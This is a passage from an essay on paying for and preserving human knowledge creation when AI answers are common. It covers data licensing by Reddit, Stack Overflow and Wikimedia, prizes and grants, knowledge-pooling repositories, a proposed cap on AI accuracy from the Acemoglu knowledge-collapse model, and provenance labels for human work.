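Charging for text can also make it harder to share. Reddit has sued Anthropic, Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, and in October 2026 it announced plans to require a login for most content, according to CNA's *Reddit puts logged in experience first as Google AI hits traffic*. The requirement would help Reddit make AI companies pay, but it would also hide that content from people without an account.

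Stack Overflow shows that a platform can earn more while its users contribute less. Its annual revenue has roughly doubled to $115 million even though new questions have almost disappeared, according to Sherwood News. Most of the money comes from products for businesses, such as Stack Internal, which 25,000 companies use. It includes an AI tool that draws on the public site's old answers. Stack Overflow also licenses its data to AI developers. The company still lost $22 million, and its owner, Prosus, has written off 68% of the purchase price, according to The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*. Customers are mostly paying for what programmers worked out years ago, so this income can continue for some time after people stop contributing to the site.

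News publishers are a more promising case because they employ people to find things out. In 2024 News Corp made a five-year deal with OpenAI, reportedly worth more than $250 million. The money could pay for reporting, but the publisher decides how to spend it.

Copyright settlements can pay writers directly. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles, with authors and publishers sharing the money. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement compensated for piracy and didn't establish a regular payment for training. Copyright also protects only the way someone expresses a discovery, not the discovery itself. If a chemist finds that a common solvent damages a certain plastic, anyone can repeat that fact in other words without paying.

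Pay-per-crawl schemes charge AI companies for access to web pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced one in 2025 that lets site owners set a price for each page an AI company's program fetches. If five companies each paid one cent for a page explaining a rare software bug, the site owner would earn five cents, and the companies could then repeat the explanation to millions of users. Paying the owner each time an AI used the explanation would better reflect its value, but would require tracing the AI's answers back to the page.

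AI developers pay individual experts to write or rate answers, but mostly for what those experts already know, and the results usually belong to one company. To get new knowledge, a developer would have to pay them to investigate questions they couldn't yet answer, and other people would benefit only if the developer published the findings.

### What Wikipedia does with the money

Wikipedia's text is free to reuse, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, charges large companies for fast and reliable access to it. According to the Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise Financial Report* (2026), this service earned $13.1 million in the financial year to June 2026, 58% more than the year before, and made a $7.4 million profit. The service had 16 paying customers and supplied 5.3% of the Foundation's revenue. The target for the following year is $18.5 million in annual contracts.

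Volunteers don't receive this money as pay, but the Foundation can use it to make their work easier. It spent $100.3 million on products and technology that year (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). One new tool prompts inexperienced editors to consider whether text they pasted might infringe copyright, and it reduced by 18% the rate at which other editors undo their changes. In the models' terms, such tools reduce the effort of aggregation but don't make exploration any easier.

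So far this hasn't stopped people from leaving. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the number of active editors is still declining, with especially steep falls in new accounts and in editors of Wikipedias in emerging languages. Fewer people now follow links to the site, where they might have noticed an error and corrected it. The Foundation therefore also wants AI companies to cite Wikipedia and link to its articles, according to Clubic's *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* (2026). Because Wikipedia depends on volunteers, a link that brings in a new editor may be worth more to it than a small fee.

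### Paying people to explore

Prizes and research grants pay for discoveries more directly than licensing does. Britain's Longitude Prize offered £8 million for a rapid test to help doctors avoid prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, and in 2024 a Swedish company won it with a test for urinary infections. A prize works well when the organisers can describe success in advance and check whether someone has achieved it, so they can't easily offer one for noticing a problem nobody else has thought of.

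Funders award grants before anyone knows the result, so grants also support people whose experiments fail. A failed experiment can save others from trying the same thing if they hear about it. But funders may choose the same fashionable topics as everyone else. Since research that uses AI covers a slightly narrower range of topics, funders could reserve some money for neglected ones.

Public money can also pay for laboratory time, instruments and open datasets that many explorers use. In Rogers' model, making individual learning easier raises the average payoff, even without a tax or a way to identify explorers.

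### Pooling what people find

Acemoglu and colleagues disagree with their critics about how likely knowledge collapse is, but both sides favour better aggregation. In the knowledge-collapse model, it adds to general knowledge and gives people more reason to learn. Kallel and El Louadi point out that it doesn't require developers to make their products worse or governments to wait for an international agreement, so a profession or a country can start alone.

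In the medical example, with the AI that leads to collapse from any starting point, each unit of doctors' effort would have to add about 4.2 times as much to general knowledge for any of that knowledge to survive in the long run. With a tenfold improvement, doctors would get the general part of a case right 81% of the time, compared with 84% before AI, and their payoff would be 0.75 instead of 0.66. These are large improvements, so pooling alone may not be enough if people cut their effort as sharply as they do in this example.

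Kallel and El Louadi call better pooling of knowledge beneficial whatever the effort elasticity, and this holds in the knowledge-collapse model. In Rogers' model, however, if a repository only makes correct answers easier to copy, more people copy and the average payoff stays the same. To raise the average payoff, the repository must also make individual learning easier or more accurate, as Boyd and Richerson's condition requires. A repository should therefore include the evidence behind each answer, the conditions in which it worked and the attempts that failed, so that readers can investigate further when the answer stops working.

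Private AI chats are the most obvious new source of explanations for the repository. After a programmer and a chatbot fix a bug that neither could explain at the start, the chatbot could search for an existing explanation. If there is none, it could draft one, remove confidential details and ask the programmer whether to publish it. Someone would still have to check the draft, because code that runs on one computer may fail on another. Many plausible but wrong explanations would make the repository worse.

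People also need a reason to contribute. Kallel and El Louadi suggest reputation systems that reward public contributions, or free access to AI in return for data or corrections. Rewarding people with reputation is probably safer than offering free access, since people who only want to keep using the AI might submit anything that qualifies.

It also matters who can read the result. Acemoglu and colleagues divide people into "islands" whose members share general knowledge only with each other. A company that keeps its employees' solutions in a private system creates such an island, even if it pools knowledge well internally. It could publish fixes for widely used software and still protect its trade secrets.

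Communities can pool knowledge openly through separate specialist AI systems instead of a single global one. A farmers' cooperative, for example, could train a system on its members' observations. Such local systems can outperform a global one that gives everyone the same weight on every topic, but they help other communities only if their owners publish what the systems learn.

Fetzer would go further and give universities, public agencies and community groups responsibility for checking claims in ways outsiders can audit. He wants institutions to share knowledge while collecting less personal data, and to reward verification as well as novelty. Rewarding verification addresses a weakness of repositories, since checking someone else's finding usually brings little credit. He also expects the United States to resist such reforms, because its economy profits from controlling and selling information.

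### Limiting the accuracy of AI advice

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a far more controversial remedy, deliberately making AI advice less accurate so that people keep learning. In their model, a regulator adds random errors to the recommendations. If the AI's own errors have a variance of 0.5 and the added errors have a variance of 1.5, the total variance is 2. In the medical example, a doctor who makes no effort would then read 78% of patients correctly instead of 92%.

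The regulator can first impose a moratorium on all AI recommendations, which makes people rely on their own learning and rebuilds general knowledge. It then allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that maximises the long-run payoff. If the AI is already less accurate than that, the cap has no effect.

The MIT Stone Center describes both phases as generally necessary, but Acemoglu and colleagues say the moratorium is unnecessary if people still have enough general knowledge. In the medical example, knowledge would recover under the 78% cap even if doctors were getting the general part right only half the time. A moratorium would speed this up, raising the share they get right to 68%, 78% and 82% over the next three generations. If general knowledge had already fallen to zero, neither phase would bring it back.

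The cap lowers the payoff of the first generation to use the AI from 0.78 to about 0.70, partly because they misread more patients. Later generations' payoff settles at 0.67 instead of falling to zero, but that is only slightly more than the 0.66 they would get with no AI at all. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by the average payoff over an unlimited future, so losses during a moratorium don't count, even if it lasts a century. A government that gave more weight to current patients could reasonably reject the policy while accepting the rest of the model.

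The right cap also depends on an effort elasticity that nobody has measured. With the lower elasticity from the earlier example, the same AI reduces the long-run payoff only from 0.74 to 0.73. Banning it would then raise later generations' payoff by 0.01 but lower the first generation's by more.

Kallel and El Louadi consider the cap politically infeasible for most uses. No developer wants to sell a worse product than its competitors, and countries would struggle to agree on a limit or check that others were following it. Accuracy also has many dimensions, so an AI could stay under the cap on a test of medical diagnosis and still give excellent advice on treatment. Users could also get around the noise. If the system added a new random error to each answer, a doctor could ask ten times and average the answers.

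Kallel and El Louadi accept that a cap might work within one sector, since some professions already regulate how people give advice. They also suggest usage warnings like those on medicines. A warning wouldn't make the advice wrong and so harm patients, but it might not make doctors work harder. A hospital might do better to keep the advice accurate and control when doctors see it.

### Making room for independent judgment

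A hospital could require doctors to record their own assessment before they see the AI's recommendation. This preserves an independent opinion, but a doctor who expects accurate advice a minute later has little reason to think hard. The hospital would also need to compare the first assessments with patients' outcomes and give doctors feedback.

A hospital could also have doctors assess a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer, to catch changes that the AI has missed. Suppose doctors assess 10% of cases this way, the AI misreads every patient with a new disease, and a doctor working independently notices something is wrong half the time. For each patient with the disease, there is a 5% chance that a doctor notices the problem. After 45 such patients, the chance that a doctor has noticed it at least once is about 90%.

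Requiring independent work in every case could lead to worse results and more work. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence against banning AI from screening. The trial didn't test how well the radiologists would later read scans alone, so regular practice without AI could still be useful.

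In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allowed, because continuous use of autopilots could weaken their skills. Medical schools and employers could likewise hold some training and exams without AI. Such exams would also restore some of the information that homework used to provide about whether students understand the material. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, asks what happens when a student's essay no longer implies that understanding. But exams mostly test whether students can find answers the examiner already has, so to practise exploration students also need projects whose results nobody knows in advance.

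Wikipedia already reserves some work for people. Jimmy Wales said in June that AI's fabrications were still too serious a problem to let it play a direct role in editing (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). His reason was accuracy, so the argument for this rule would weaken if AI became more reliable. An institution that wants to preserve human judgment even then needs a different reason, such as keeping independent critics available in case the AI is wrong.

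Moral and political questions may be the strongest reason for institutions to sustain original human work. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people hear evidence, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the country's abortion law in 2017, and 66% of voters approved the constitutional change the following year. Random selection brings in people who might never write a petition or an article, and whose views might therefore be missing from an AI's training data.

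The Irish assembly met before chatbots were common, so it can't show whether excluding AI improves such discussions. An assembly could ask members to write down their own views and hear from the people affected before anyone consults a chatbot. AI could then help with translation or summaries, and members could check whether the summaries left out a minority's objection. Organisers could test this approach by giving some groups AI from the start and others only after they had deliberated.

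### Labels for human work

Provenance labels, which record where a piece of work came from, could help buyers pay for human work and help AI developers find it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, video and sound in a way that machines can detect, unless the tool only assists with standard editing. Other schemes label human work. The Authors Guild in the United States, for example, lets writers certify that a person wrote their book, but the certification relies largely on the writers' honesty.

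Labels are easier to attach to photographs than to text. A camera can add a signed record to an image and editing software can update it, but anyone can retype a chatbot's answer and remove its marks. A missing AI label therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote a text.

Knowing who wrote a text also doesn't show whether it contains a discovery. Other roofers, and AI developers looking for new knowledge, would find a label much more useful if it recorded who had tested a roofing method, when, and on which kinds of roof.
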